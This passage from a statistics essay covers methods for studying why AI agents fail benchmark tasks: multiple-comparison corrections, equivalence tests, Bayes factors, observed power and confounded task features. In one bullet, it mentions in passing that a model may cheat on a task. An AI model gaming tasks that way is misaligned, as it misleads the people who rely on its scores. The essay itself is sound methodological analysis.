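((2.64 + 0.84) / 0.310)² + 3,

or about 129 tasks. A single test takes 85.

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold | Tasks needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 |
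|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 85 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 129 |
| 24 | 0.0021 | 163 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 198 |

The first few extra features increase the required number of tasks the most. Going from one test to six adds 44 tasks, while going from 24 to 100 adds only 35. An analyst who tests six features on 85 tasks has about a 57% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, down from 80% with one feature.

With very few tasks, correction can make a significant result impossible. In the invented five-task example at the start, the smallest possible p-value was 0.017, so no feature could pass the corrected threshold for six features, 0.0083. With 22 tasks, a feature needs an observed correlation of about 0.55 to pass, compared with 0.42 for a single test.

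Correcting for multiple comparisons removes few significant results when the effects are strong. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of whether language models flag errors, used Holm's method on 48 comparisons across 12 combinations of models and task sets. Ten combinations had at least one significant comparison before correction, and nine still did afterwards. Correction had a larger effect when Mandujano Reyes compared six models whose accuracies were within about five points of each other. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

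### Twenty-five features of METR's tasks

In 2026, an analyst tested about 25 features of METR's tasks to find out why AI agents do far better on some kinds of task than on others. A popular explanation was that agents are best at software tasks where they can easily check their work and don't need new ideas.

Properties like these are harder to measure than lines of code, so the analyst had a language model, GPT-5.4, grade each task in HCAST and RE-Bench. It worked inside the task's environment with the same tools as an agent attempting the task, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could check its exact score any number of times, whether the task resembled those that AI companies train on, and whether an agent could solve it by combining known approaches. The analyst left out METR's shortest tasks, which recent models nearly always pass.

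The outcome was how much harder each task was for the models than expected, rather than the plain failure rate. The analyst used two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6). For each model, they took the success rate that METR's fitted curve predicts from the time people need for the task and subtracted the model's actual success rate. They then averaged the four differences, so a positive value means the task was harder than expected. A feature could therefore succeed only by explaining something that human completion time did not.

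Before running the full analysis, the analyst developed the features and grading instructions on a small subset of tasks, and named three features as the most promising and a longer list as worth testing. One of the three covered tasks that need no new ideas and whose solutions take little effort to check. Another covered tasks that an agent can solve either by a routine approach or by improving its score step by step with known methods.

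The analyst measured each feature's relation to the outcome in three ways: a Pearson correlation, a difference in averages, and how well the feature predicted whether a task was easier or harder than expected. For each measure, they computed a bootstrap confidence interval and a wider one with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. They used 90% intervals, which leave a 5% risk of error on the relevant side, because they had predicted the direction of each effect.

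The result was almost entirely null. The three chosen features had small effects with wide intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. On the longer list, only whether known approaches are enough to solve the task was significant in the expected direction after correction, though only narrowly and on one of the three measures. This result is weaker than it looks because the correction accounted for the number of features but not for all the combinations of feature and measure.

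The analyst considered the Bonferroni correction too strict here because it ignores correlations between features. Several features were combinations of others, so the shuffling method would have suited the data better. But few features were significant even without correction, so a less strict method would probably not have changed the overall result.

The analyst still believes that agents have uneven abilities and offers several reasons why the study may have missed the cause:

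- The tasks may be too similar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have automatic scoring.
- Yes-or-no answers are crude, some definitions were vague, and GPT-5.4 didn't have reference solutions that could have shown how much original thinking a task required.
- The outcome is noisy. The human completion times are imprecise, and a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly.
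- Several causes may act together and correlate with each other, so that no single feature stands out.

These explanations are plausible, but the analyst thought of them after seeing the results. Some are easy to test, for example by replacing the yes-or-no answers with scores from 1 to 10, or by using another grader with access to the solutions to check how reliable the first one was. But each change adds another set of tests on the same tasks. The analyst recognized this problem, noting that it would be hard to improve the method without bias.

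### Choices that nobody counts

A study of one feature can still involve many statistical tests. An analyst interested in solution length could count lines, characters or tokens. The outcome could be the failure rate or whether every model failed, and the analyst could keep or drop tasks with suspicious tests. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses of one feature. If the analyst tries several and reports only the best, the published p-value is too small, even if every analysis was reasonable.

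Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011. Mandl and colleagues measured its effect using hospital data on whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications. They combined two ways of handling missing values, two models for estimating oxygen levels, two ways of tuning these models, two ways of averaging and three forms of the final test, which gave 48 analyses. They then replaced the real complications with random ones, so any significant result would be a false positive. At least one of the 48 analyses was significant in about 70% of data sets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000.

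More data did not reduce the false positives, because they came from choosing among analyses. The smallest-p-value version of the shuffling method kept the false-positive rate at 5%. It suits this problem because the 48 analyses of the same data overlap heavily, but it works only if the analyst lists all of them.

In 2014, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a harder case, which they called the "garden of forking paths", where an analyst runs only one test but chooses it after looking at the data. Suppose a plot suggests that models fail more often on tasks with long solutions, but only among tasks that use several libraries, and the analyst tests length on those tasks alone. With a different plot, the analyst would have tested a different subset, so the p-value is too small even though only one test was run. No correction for multiple tests can fix this, because nobody can list the tests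 the analyst would have run on other data.

### Running fewer tests

**Naming features in advance** is the simplest remedy. In preregistration, the analyst publishes a dated plan that fixes the features, the outcome, the tasks and the test before seeing the results. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167 for three named features, compared with 0.002 for all 25. The analyst can still explore the other 22 features, as long as the report presents those results separately.

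Preregistration is less convincing when the results are already public, as they are for many benchmarks, because the analyst may have seen them. Waiting for new models only partly solves this. Lee and colleagues found that the difficulty ranking of the same 500 tasks was almost identical for earlier and later agents, so someone who knows which tasks the old models failed can largely predict the new failure rates.

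**Combining the features into one score** replaces the family of tests with a single test. METR's messiness score, for example, adds up several properties that make a task resemble untidy real work. An analyst could combine the six complexity features by putting them on a common scale and averaging them with weights chosen in advance.

A combined score suits features that measure roughly the same thing. Suppose each of the six features has a correlation of 0.2 with failure and 0.5 with each of the others. Their average then has a correlation of 0.26 with failure, which takes about 112 tasks to detect, compared with about 298 to detect any particular feature with a Bonferroni correction. But if only one feature matters, with a correlation of 0.3, and the six are unrelated to each other, the average has a correlation of only 0.12. Detecting that takes about 520 tasks, compared with 129 for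 six corrected tests. Even a clear result for the combined score doesn't show which features matter.

**Testing on fresh tasks** also works when the analyst has lost count of how many features they tried. They can explore one set of tasks freely, pick the most promising feature and test only that one on tasks they haven't examined. Mandl and colleagues quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who would not take a discovery seriously until the same analysis gave similar results on different data, because "there are hundreds of ways to analyse the dullest dataset".

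Splitting the tasks lowers statistical power. Suppose an analyst has 129 tasks and six unrelated features, one of which has a true correlation of 0.3 with failure. Testing all six features on all the tasks with a Bonferroni correction detects this correlation 80% of the time. If the analyst instead explores 44 tasks and keeps 85 for the final test, we calculate that the right feature has the strongest correlation in the first set about 64% of the time. The final test then detects it 80% of the time, so the whole procedure succeeds only about half the time. Splitting is therefore worthwhile mainly when the analyst can't list the tests or wants to explore very freely.

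### The case against correction

Some researchers think exploratory studies should not correct for multiple tests at all. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that correction assumes chance explains everything in the data, which no scientist really believes. He thought it better to follow some false leads than to miss an important finding. Thomas Perneger added in 1998 that correction tests the wrong hypothesis, since researchers rarely want to know whether all their null hypotheses are true at once. He also found it absurd that how a researcher interprets one result should depend on how many other tests they ran.

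These arguments are somewhat persuasive for task features. Exploring existing data takes little effort, and the next analyst can check a false lead on another benchmark. Missing a real feature may do more harm than following a false lead, because people rarely return to a feature once a paper has reported that it is unrelated to failure.

Specialists also disagree about whether exploratory analyses need correction for multiple testing. According to *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, some authors recommend correcting them because chance findings are so likely. Ralf Bender and Stefan Lange recommend correction only for well-defined hypotheses, since exploratory tests often have no clear structure.

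Contrary to Perneger's last point, other tests matter when they influence which result gets attention. A p-value of 0.07 for a feature chosen in advance has its usual meaning. But if an analyst highlights that value because it is the smallest of six, chance alone would produce a smallest value at least that low about a third of the time if the tests are independent. Rothman's objection is also weaker here than in epidemiology, because it is realistic that none of six simple code measures may predict failure on BCB-Hard. Sharifloo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

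Analysts can also correct for multiple tests without discarding any leads. An exploratory report can list the estimate, unadjusted p-value and adjusted p-value for every feature, and state how many tests the analyst ran. Readers who agree with Rothman can follow up the strongest correlations, and others can see how easily chance could have produced them. Benjamini-Hochberg is a good choice for a long list, because someone planning a follow-up study can tolerate a few false leads. If an analyst tests 151 features at the 0.05 level, as many as Lee and colleagues computed, and none is related to failure, the analyst should still expect seven or eight to be significant by chance. Following up all of them would soon use up the effort that exploration saved.

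## What a non-significant result supports

None of the 18 regressions on HumanEval, MBPP and BCB-Hard was significant. Sharifloo and colleagues describe these results sometimes as a weak association and sometimes as no correlation. Neither is the same as failing to detect a relation, and each claim needs different evidence.

A non-significant result supports the statement "we detected no relation," which means only that the test's p-value was above the threshold. "Any relation is small" is a claim about the tasks, and it needs evidence against strong correlations. "There is no relation" means that the correlation is exactly zero, which no number of tasks can establish, because a correlation of 0.001 would produce almost identical data.

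Researchers often state the last claim when they have evidence only for the first. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all relied on a non-significant result.

### The premise that fails

To get from "not significant" to "complexity does not explain failures", an analyst needs three premises:

1. If complexity were related to failure, the test would have been significant.
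2. The test was not significant.
3. The six features capture what makes code complex.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but the first is false as it stands, because a test with low power often misses a real relation. With 20 tasks, a true correlation of 0.3 gives a significant result only about 25% of the time. With all 378 MBPP tasks, a true correlation of 0.2 gives a significant result about 97% of the time, but a true correlation of 0.1 does so only about half the time.

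Specifying a strength of correlation fixes the premise: if the correlation on MBPP were 0.2 or more, the test would almost certainly have been significant. Since it was not, a correlation that strong is unlikely, and any relation is probably small.

If non-significance alone counts as proof of no relation, that conclusion is easier to reach with a small sample. In *Detecting a lack of association*, Goertzen and Cribbie (2010) simulated data with a true correlation of 0.2. With 50 observations, 71% of the tests were not significant, and with 100 observations about half were not. They point out that with three observations, a researcher using this standard would almost always conclude that there is no relation.

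Medical researchers have made this mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial comparing two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

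Several non-significant results can together show a clear relation. Altman and Bland mention 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were significant, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Correlations can be combined in the same way. If four benchmarks with 50 tasks each all give a correlation of 0.2, each p-value is about 0.16, but we calculate that the combined p-value is about 0.005.

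The third premise is also doubtful in the four-benchmark study. Recursion, where a function calls itself, has an average value of 0.03 on BCB-Hard, so at most about five of the 148 reference solutions use it. A non-significant result for recursion is therefore very weak evidence about whether recursion makes tasks harder. Sharifloo and colleagues acknowledge that recursion and data structures are rare in these benchmarks, and that they didn't measure prompt complexity.

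### What the intervals exclude

When readers are told there is "no evidence" of a relation, Altman and Bland advise them to look for an estimate of its strength. The four-benchmark study doesn't report its non-significant correlations, but the number of tasks limits how large they can be. On MBPP, a correlation above about 0.10 would have been significant. Even if the observed correlation was just below that, the upper end of its 95% interval would be only about 0.20.

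We calculated the same limits for the other benchmarks using Fisher's intervals, assuming that each analysis included every task unless the table gives a different number of tasks.

| Tasks | Upper end of the interval if the observed correlation is zero | Upper end if it just misses significance |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 378 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| HumanEval, 164 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| BCB-Hard, 148 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
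| BCB-Hard, if only 22 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Any benchmark of 20 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The MBPP result is informative because it shows that each feature probably accounts for no more than about 4% of the variation in measured failure rates (a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.04). A non-significant result from 20 tasks rules out almost none of the correlations that an analyst would seriously expect.

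The MBPP limit is approximate because the intervals assume normally distributed failure rates, and failure rates with so many ties are far from normal. The ties also lower the maximum possible Spearman correlation, so 0.2 is almost a third of that maximum. The result applies only to simple programs. MBPP's reference solutions average 6.7 lines, compared with 29.5 on LiveCodeBench, so we can't tell from MBPP whether models would struggle with 30-line solutions.

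### Testing whether a correlation is small

An equivalence test turns the usual test around. The null hypothesis becomes that the correlation is at least as strong as some limit, and the analyst needs evidence to reject it. A small sample then makes it harder to claim that a relation is negligible. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before looking at the results, choose the smallest correlation that would matter, such as 0.2 in either direction.
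2. Convert the observed correlation and the limit to Fisher's scale.
3. Test whether the correlation is below the upper limit. Subtract the limit from the observed value and multiply by √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of tasks. The result has to be -1.645 or lower.
4. Test whether the correlation is above the lower limit. Add the limit to the observed value and multiply by √(*n* − 3). The result has to be 1.645 or higher.
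5. Conclude that the correlation is smaller than the limit only if both tests pass.

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.05 on 378 tasks. On Fisher's scale, 0.05 is 0.050 and 0.2 is 0.203. The upper test gives (0.050 − 0.203) × √375, or -2.96, with a p-value of about 0.002. The lower test gives (0.050 + 0.203) × √375, or 4.9, which is far beyond the cutoff for significance. The analyst can conclude that the correlation is between -0.2 and 0.2.

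With the same correlation on 20 tasks, the upper test gives a statistic of -0.153 × √17 = -0.63 and a p-value of about 0.26. The lower test gives a statistic of 1.04 and a p-value of about 0.15. Neither result is significant, so the analyst can't rule out a correlation of 0.2 in either direction.

The procedure gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. The interval runs from about -0.03 to 0.13 with 378 tasks, and from -0.34 to 0.42 with 20. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because the true correlation can't be both above the upper limit and below the lower one, so only one of the two tests can pass wrongly.

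Lakens points out that an ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. These examples use a limit of 0.2. The LiveCodeBench correlation comes from the study's best R-squared, and the others are invented.

| Observed correlation | Tasks | Significantly different from zero? | Significantly smaller than 0.2? | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 378 | No | Yes | Any relation is small |
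| 0.11 | 378 | Yes | Yes | There is a relation, but it is small |
| 0.57 (LiveCodeBench) | 175 | Yes | No | There is a relation, and it may matter |
| 0.05 | 20 | No | No | The data can't settle the question |

Planning an equivalence test requires slightly more tasks than planning to detect a correlation of the same size. If the true correlation is zero, the number needed for 80% power is about

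((1.645 + 1.28) / *z*)² + 3,

where *z* is the limit on Fisher's scale. The 1.28 replaces the earlier 0.84 because the estimate can miss on either side, and each side may take up only half of the 20% chance of failure.

| Limit | Tasks needed for 80% power | Fewest tasks with which the test can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 212 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 854 | 272 |

With fewer tasks than the number in the last column, the 90% interval is too wide to fit between the limits, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. Of the four benchmarks, only MBPP has the 212 tasks needed for a limit of 0.2. HumanEval, with 164 tasks, would have about a 65% chance of passing.

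The simulations by Goertzen and Cribbie agree with these figures. With a limit of 0.2, the test based on Fisher's scale never passed with 50 observations and passed 26% of the time with 100. With 1,000 observations and a limit of 0.1, the test passed 87% of the time when the true correlation was zero, but only 48% when it was 0.05. Analysts who expect a weak relation therefore need many more tasks than the table shows.

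A claim that none of six features matters requires all six to pass the equivalence test. This needs no correction for multiple testing. If any feature's true correlation exceeds the limit, that feature has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of making the claim falsely is also at most 5%. An analyst who instead picks out whichever features passed does need a correction.

### Defending the limit

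The result depends on the limit, so the analyst has to be able to justify it, ideally by the decision the result will inform. For example, a benchmark maker may want to predict how hard individual new tasks will be. A feature with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the typical prediction error by only about 2%, so the maker could reasonably treat anything weaker as useless. Someone comparing the average difficulty of two large benchmarks might need a much lower limit.

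Analysts who have no decision to guide them can base the limit on the resources they have. Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect that the study has enough power to examine. For 20 tasks and 80% power, we calculate that this is a correlation of about 0.61. Reporting that limit shows that the study could rule out only very strong relations. Lakens recommends using conventional values, such as 0.1 for a small correlation and 0.3 for a medium one, only when nothing better is available.

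Lakens also describes Uri Simonsohn's proposal for replication studies, which sets the limit at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. With LiveCodeBench's 175 tasks, that effect is a correlation of about 0.12. If a replication shows that the correlation is smaller than this, the original study was too small to detect it reliably, which casts doubt on the original finding.

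A limit chosen after seeing the data has little value, because an analyst whose 90% interval ends at 0.13 can choose 0.15 and call the correlation negligible. Since benchmark results are often public before the analysis begins, also reporting the interval helps readers apply their own limits. Passing an equivalence test doesn't show that the relation is too small to interest anyone. Lakens recommends stating the limit in the abstract if the abstract claims equivalence.

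A limit in percentage points is often clearer than a limit on the correlation, because the same correlation can correspond to effects of different sizes on different benchmarks. Failure rates have a standard deviation of about 13 points on MBPP and 38 on LiveCodeBench. With a correlation of 0.2, a difference of one standard deviation in the feature therefore goes with a difference in failure rate of about 3 points on MBPP and 8 on LiveCodeBench. A correlation can also pass the test merely because the tasks vary little in the feature. For these reasons, an analyst might prefer a limit such as five percentage points of failure per ten lines of code.

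### Bayes factors for no relation

Bayes factors can also measure support for a correlation of exactly zero. Unlike the upper limit used earlier for p-values, they require a prior, which specifies how likely each possible correlation would be if a relation existed. The choice of prior can greatly change the Bayes factor.

Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015), in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, reanalyzed nine attempts to repeat a finding that lonely people take warmer baths and showers. One attempt had 365 participants and found a correlation of 0.02. With a prior that treated every correlation from -1 to 1 as equally likely, the data favoured no relation by 14.6 to one. With a prior that allowed only positive correlations, the ratio was 11.8 to one. With priors based on two original studies, which had found correlations of 0.37 and 0.57, the ratios were about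 29 to one and 7,003 to one.

All four numbers come from the same data. They differ because a correlation of 0.02 counts heavily against a theory that predicts a strong relation, but much less against one that allows weak relations. We calculated this effect for the two examples from the equivalence test, where the observed correlation was 0.05.

| If a relation exists, its correlation is equally likely to be anywhere from | Ratio favouring no relation, 378 tasks | Ratio favouring no relation, 20 tasks |
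|---|---|---|
| -1 to 1 | 9.7 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| -0.3 to 0.3 | 2.9 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

The moderate support for no relation, a ratio of 3.5 to one from only 20 tasks, depends on the wide prior. That prior gives 60% of its weight to correlations stronger than 0.4 in either direction, and the data are evidence against most of those. For an analyst who expects task features to have weak correlations, the same 20 tasks provide almost no evidence either way.

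With a wide prior, the Bayes factor can favour no relation even when the correlation is significant. Another of the nine attempts had 494 participants, a correlation of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.03, yet its Bayes factor slightly favoured no relation, by 1.7 to one.

Statisticians disagree about the best default prior. *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations* (Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2012) adapts one from regression models. *A tutorial on Bayesian hypothesis testing of correlation coefficients* (Mulder, Pfadt and Wagenmakers, 2025) argues that this prior gives unrealistic weight to correlations near -1 and 1, and uses the uniform prior instead. The free program JASP implements the tutorial's method and can also handle ordered categories, such as the number of models that failed a task.

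An analyst can report the Bayes factor for two or three reasonable priors. If all the Bayes factors strongly favour the absence of a relation, the choice among these priors is unimportant. The equivalence test is a more direct way to check whether a relation is too small to matter, because this kind of Bayes factor compares a relation of exactly zero with other values.

### Why observed power adds nothing

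After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate the power of their test by treating the effect they observed as the true effect. If this "observed power" is high, they argue, the test would have found a real relation, so there probably isn't one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) found articles in 19 journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment to interpret non-significant results.

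Observed power is the chance that an exact repeat of a study would be significant if the true effect equaled the estimate. It can't help interpret a non-significant result because the p-value determines it. In a standard test of a correlation, observed power is below about 50% whenever the result is not significant. For the correlation of -0.34 on ProjDevBench, it was calculated earlier as 30%. That figure can help someone plan a larger study, but it adds no information about the correlation beyond the p-value of 0.14.

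The argument also ranks evidence in the wrong order. Suppose two benchmarks give p-values of 0.08 and 0.60, so their observed power is about 42% and 8%, respectively. By the researchers' reasoning, the first benchmark provides better evidence for no relation, although its data fit that hypothesis less well.

Two papers respond to the critics of observed power. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that the calculation is often uninformative for a single test, but objects to citing the 2001 article against every use of observed effects in power calculations. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that analysts trust power calculations made before a study too much and later ones too little. The source of the assumed effect matters more than when power is calculated. If the assumed correlation comes from other studies, the p-value no longer determines the power.

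Even when a test has high power, a confidence interval is more useful once the data exist, because it uses the observed result, while power describes only what was likely beforehand. The MBPP analysis had about a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, but a non-significant result would not always rule out 0.2 with great confidence. If the observed correlation was just under 0.10, the 95% interval reaches almost exactly to 0.2.

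Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the difference with two urns. One contains nine green balls and one blue ball, and the other contains nine green balls and one orange ball. Someone who draws 22 balls from the second urn, replacing each one, has a 90% chance of seeing orange at least once and identifying the urn. But drawing 22 green balls is equally likely from either urn, so that result provides no evidence about which urn was used, even though the study had 90% power.

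### Comparing LiveCodeBench with the other benchmarks

Concluding that complexity matters more on LiveCodeBench than on BCB-Hard requires a test of the difference between the two results. A significant result on LiveCodeBench and a non-significant one on BCB-Hard are not enough, because the difference between two such results is often not significant itself (Gelman and Stern, 2006, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*).

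Two estimates may not differ significantly even when their p-values are much further apart than the 0.04 and 0.08 compared earlier. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would call strong evidence and no evidence, respectively. If they come from two identical experiments, the gap between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

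To compare correlations from two separate sets of tasks, the analyst converts both to Fisher's scale and divides their difference by √(1/(*n*₁ − 3) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3)), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks. The best LiveCodeBench correlation, 0.57, becomes 0.641 (calculated from the unrounded correlation) and the BCB-Hard correlation, 0.38, becomes 0.400, a difference of 0.241. The p-value depends on how the inconsistent BCB-Hard figures arose.

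| Assumption about BCB-Hard | Standard error of the difference | P-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.38, 148 tasks | 0.113 | 0.03 |
| Correlation 0.38, 22 tasks | 0.242 | 0.32 |
| Correlation 0.15, 148 tasks | 0.113 | About 0.00001 |

If the regression used 22 tasks, the data don't show that the benchmarks differ. If the published R-squared was an unsquared correlation of 0.15, the difference is very clear. With a correlation of 0.38 on all 148 tasks, the evidence for a difference is modest.

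The p-values in the table also somewhat overstate the evidence for a difference. The 0.57 is for the best of six features on LiveCodeBench, and that feature may not be one of the two behind the 0.38. A fair comparison would choose one feature beforehand and use it on both benchmarks.

The correlation on LiveCodeBench (0.57) differs from those on HumanEval and MBPP, provided the study used all their tasks. Even if those two correlations only just missed significance, we calculate that each would differ from 0.57 with a p-value of about 0.00001 or lower. But this doesn't show that an extra line of code matters more on LiveCodeBench. Its solutions probably vary more in length, so comparing the slopes would be fairer.

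The same mistake is common when researchers compare two features within one data set. *When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, describes a study that related men's sexual orientation to their siblings. The number of older brothers had a significant effect and the number of older sisters did not, but the two effects do not appear to differ significantly from each other. In a benchmark, two features measured on the same tasks have related errors, so the formula above doesn't apply. The analyst can instead resample the tasks many times and calculate the difference between the two correlations each time. Mulder and colleagues' software also has a test for this case.

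### A conclusion that fits the data

Sharifloo and colleagues conclude that "code complexity alone cannot systematically explain LLM failures across benchmarks". This is more careful than saying that complexity doesn't matter, and the data largely support it. The best evidence is the significant result on LiveCodeBench, where even the strongest feature left about two thirds of the variation unexplained. They also reported each benchmark separately, included the non-significant results, examined failed tasks by hand and released their data.

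Two parts of the conclusion go too far. The "weak association" on BCB-Hard isn't established, because the published figures are compatible with either a weak relation or a fairly strong one. The researchers also suggest that the meaning of the tasks and the peculiarities of each benchmark probably matter more than complexity. They found many such problems among the 114 tasks that every model failed, but they didn't report how often the same problems occur in tasks that models passed, so we can't tell whether these problems are more strongly related to failure than complexity is.

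A revised conclusion might read:

On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the reference solution was more complex. The best of our six measures accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates (correlation 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.66). On HumanEval and MBPP, where solutions average six to seven lines, we detected no relation, and correlations above about 0.3 on HumanEval and 0.2 on MBPP are unlikely. On BCB-Hard, we can't tell whether complexity is related to failure. No single measure accounted for most of the variation on any benchmark, but we did not test all six together.

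The statement about HumanEval and MBPP assumes that all their tasks entered the regressions, which the researchers could confirm from their scripts.

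## From correlation to explanation

The correlation on LiveCodeBench is far too strong to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show that complex code makes models fail. Problems with long reference solutions might be hard for some other reason, such as requiring an obscure algorithm. A very small p-value doesn't rule out a confounder, which is a third factor that affects both the feature and the failure rate.

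### Features that stand in for one another

On LiveCodeBench, Sharifloo and colleagues report relatively high R-squared values for solution length, function calls and cyclomatic complexity. These features could be separate influences or several measurements of the same one, since longer programs usually have more calls and branches. The researchers tested each feature on its own, so we can't tell which is the case from their results.

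Software engineers have argued about this overlap for decades. In 1988, Martin Shepperd argued that for many kinds of software, cyclomatic complexity is only a stand-in for the number of lines of code, and often a worse predictor. In 2001, Khaled El Emam and colleagues found that several complexity measures were associated with faults in a large C++ system, but none of the associations remained after they controlled for the size of each unit of code.

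The overlap between cyclomatic complexity and length may be weaker in short programs. In 2014, Davy Landman, Alexander Serebrenik and Jurgen Vinju analyzed 17.8 million Java methods and found only a moderate correlation between the two. The correlation was stronger when they added up the methods in larger units of code. Solutions in benchmarks like these are often about the size of a single method, so an analyst should measure the overlap instead of assuming it.

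Analysts often try to separate the effects of overlapping features with multiple regression, which puts several features into one equation. Each coefficient then estimates one feature's effect with the others held constant. With few tasks, these coefficients can be very unstable. In this invented example, six models attempt a set of eight tasks twice.

| Lines in reference solution | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
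|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches in reference solution | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Models that failed, first run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Models that failed, second run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The number of failures changes by one on four of the tasks and stays the same on the rest. The regressions give these results:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
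| Extra failures per ten lines, length alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra failures per ten lines, branches held constant | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Extra failures per branch, length held constant | 0.75 | -0.25 |
| R-squared with both features | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An analyst would conclude from the first run that only branches matter (p = 0.02), and from the second that only length matters (p = 0.006) and that extra branches might even help. The fit is equally good both times, so the analyst couldn't detect the problem from R-squared.

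The coefficients are unstable because the two features have a correlation of 0.956. On the first two and last two tasks, there is exactly one branch for every five lines, so only the middle four tasks can separate the features. In general, if two features have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each coefficient is

1 / √(1 − *r*²)

times what it would be if the features were unrelated. Here the factor is 3.4, and making up for it would take about 11.5 times as many tasks. In ProjDevBench, the benchmark of 20 programming projects, lines changed and number of files have a correlation of 0.746. For separating these two features, we calculate that the 20 projects are worth about nine with unrelated features.

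The best way to separate the effects of correlated features is to add tasks on which the features differ, such as tasks with long solutions but few branches. If no such tasks are available, the analyst can report how much the features explain together without estimating each one's share.

Plotting features separately hides the correlations between them. In *RoadmapBench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 115 tasks, each requiring an agent to upgrade a real program to its next version. They plotted the share of tasks solved against the number of files changed, lines changed and subtasks, and called all three strong predictors of difficulty. But they also reported a strong correlation between files and lines changed, so those two plots may largely show the same relation.

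Size also doesn't account for some large differences in results. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.1% of all tasks but 64.3% of the 14 user-interface tasks. Most of those 14 come from two programs with median changes of 6,575 and 20,339 lines, compared with 3,714 for the whole benchmark.

### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues at METR had noticed that agents struggle with messy tasks, and they tried to separate the effect of messiness from that of task length. They listed 16 yes-or-no properties that make a task resemble messy real work, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up, an environment that changes while the agent works, or a novel situation. Two contractors and a researcher labeled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for these properties, and each task's messiness score is the number it has.

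The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To allow for length, they subtracted the success rate that each task's length predicts from its actual success rate, then fitted a line to the remainder. Each additional messy property went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. R-squared was 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length doesn't explain.

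Kwa and colleagues warn that messiness is correlated with length, and that very few short tasks are messy. Subtracting the effect of length fully requires measuring length accurately. If human completion times understate the length of messy tasks, some of the effect of length will remain and look like an effect of messiness.

Completion times also depend on who does the work. In a separate experiment on METR's own code, one task required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor who didn't know the code 93 minutes, and models failed it in all 30 runs. Across the experiment's tasks, models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. "Task length" can therefore include the time needed to learn unfamiliar code.

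METR also warns that it chose the 16 properties because it expected them to make tasks harder and they seemed relevant to how current models perform. This probably makes the relation look stronger than it would for a neutral list, and METR expects the score to work less well for much older or newer models. The later study of about 25 features of METR's tasks, which used a similar outcome and newer models, found almost no relation. That study differed in other ways too, so it doesn't show that the choice of properties produced METR's result.

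### Features recorded during the attempt

The strongest correlations in ProjDevBench are with agent behavior rather than task features. Lu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of -0.73 between a project's score and the number of tokens the agents used, and -0.67 between its score and the number of turns they took. Both are highly significant even with 20 projects. The correlation between score and one task feature, the number of lines changed in the reference solution, was -0.34.

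Token and turn counts describe the attempt, and they may be results of difficulty. An agent can stop once its program passes its tests, and otherwise keeps debugging. Projects that are hard for agents will then have both low scores and long attempts, even if long attempts don't lower scores. Lu and colleagues interpret the result similarly, writing that harder problems compel agents to interact for longer.

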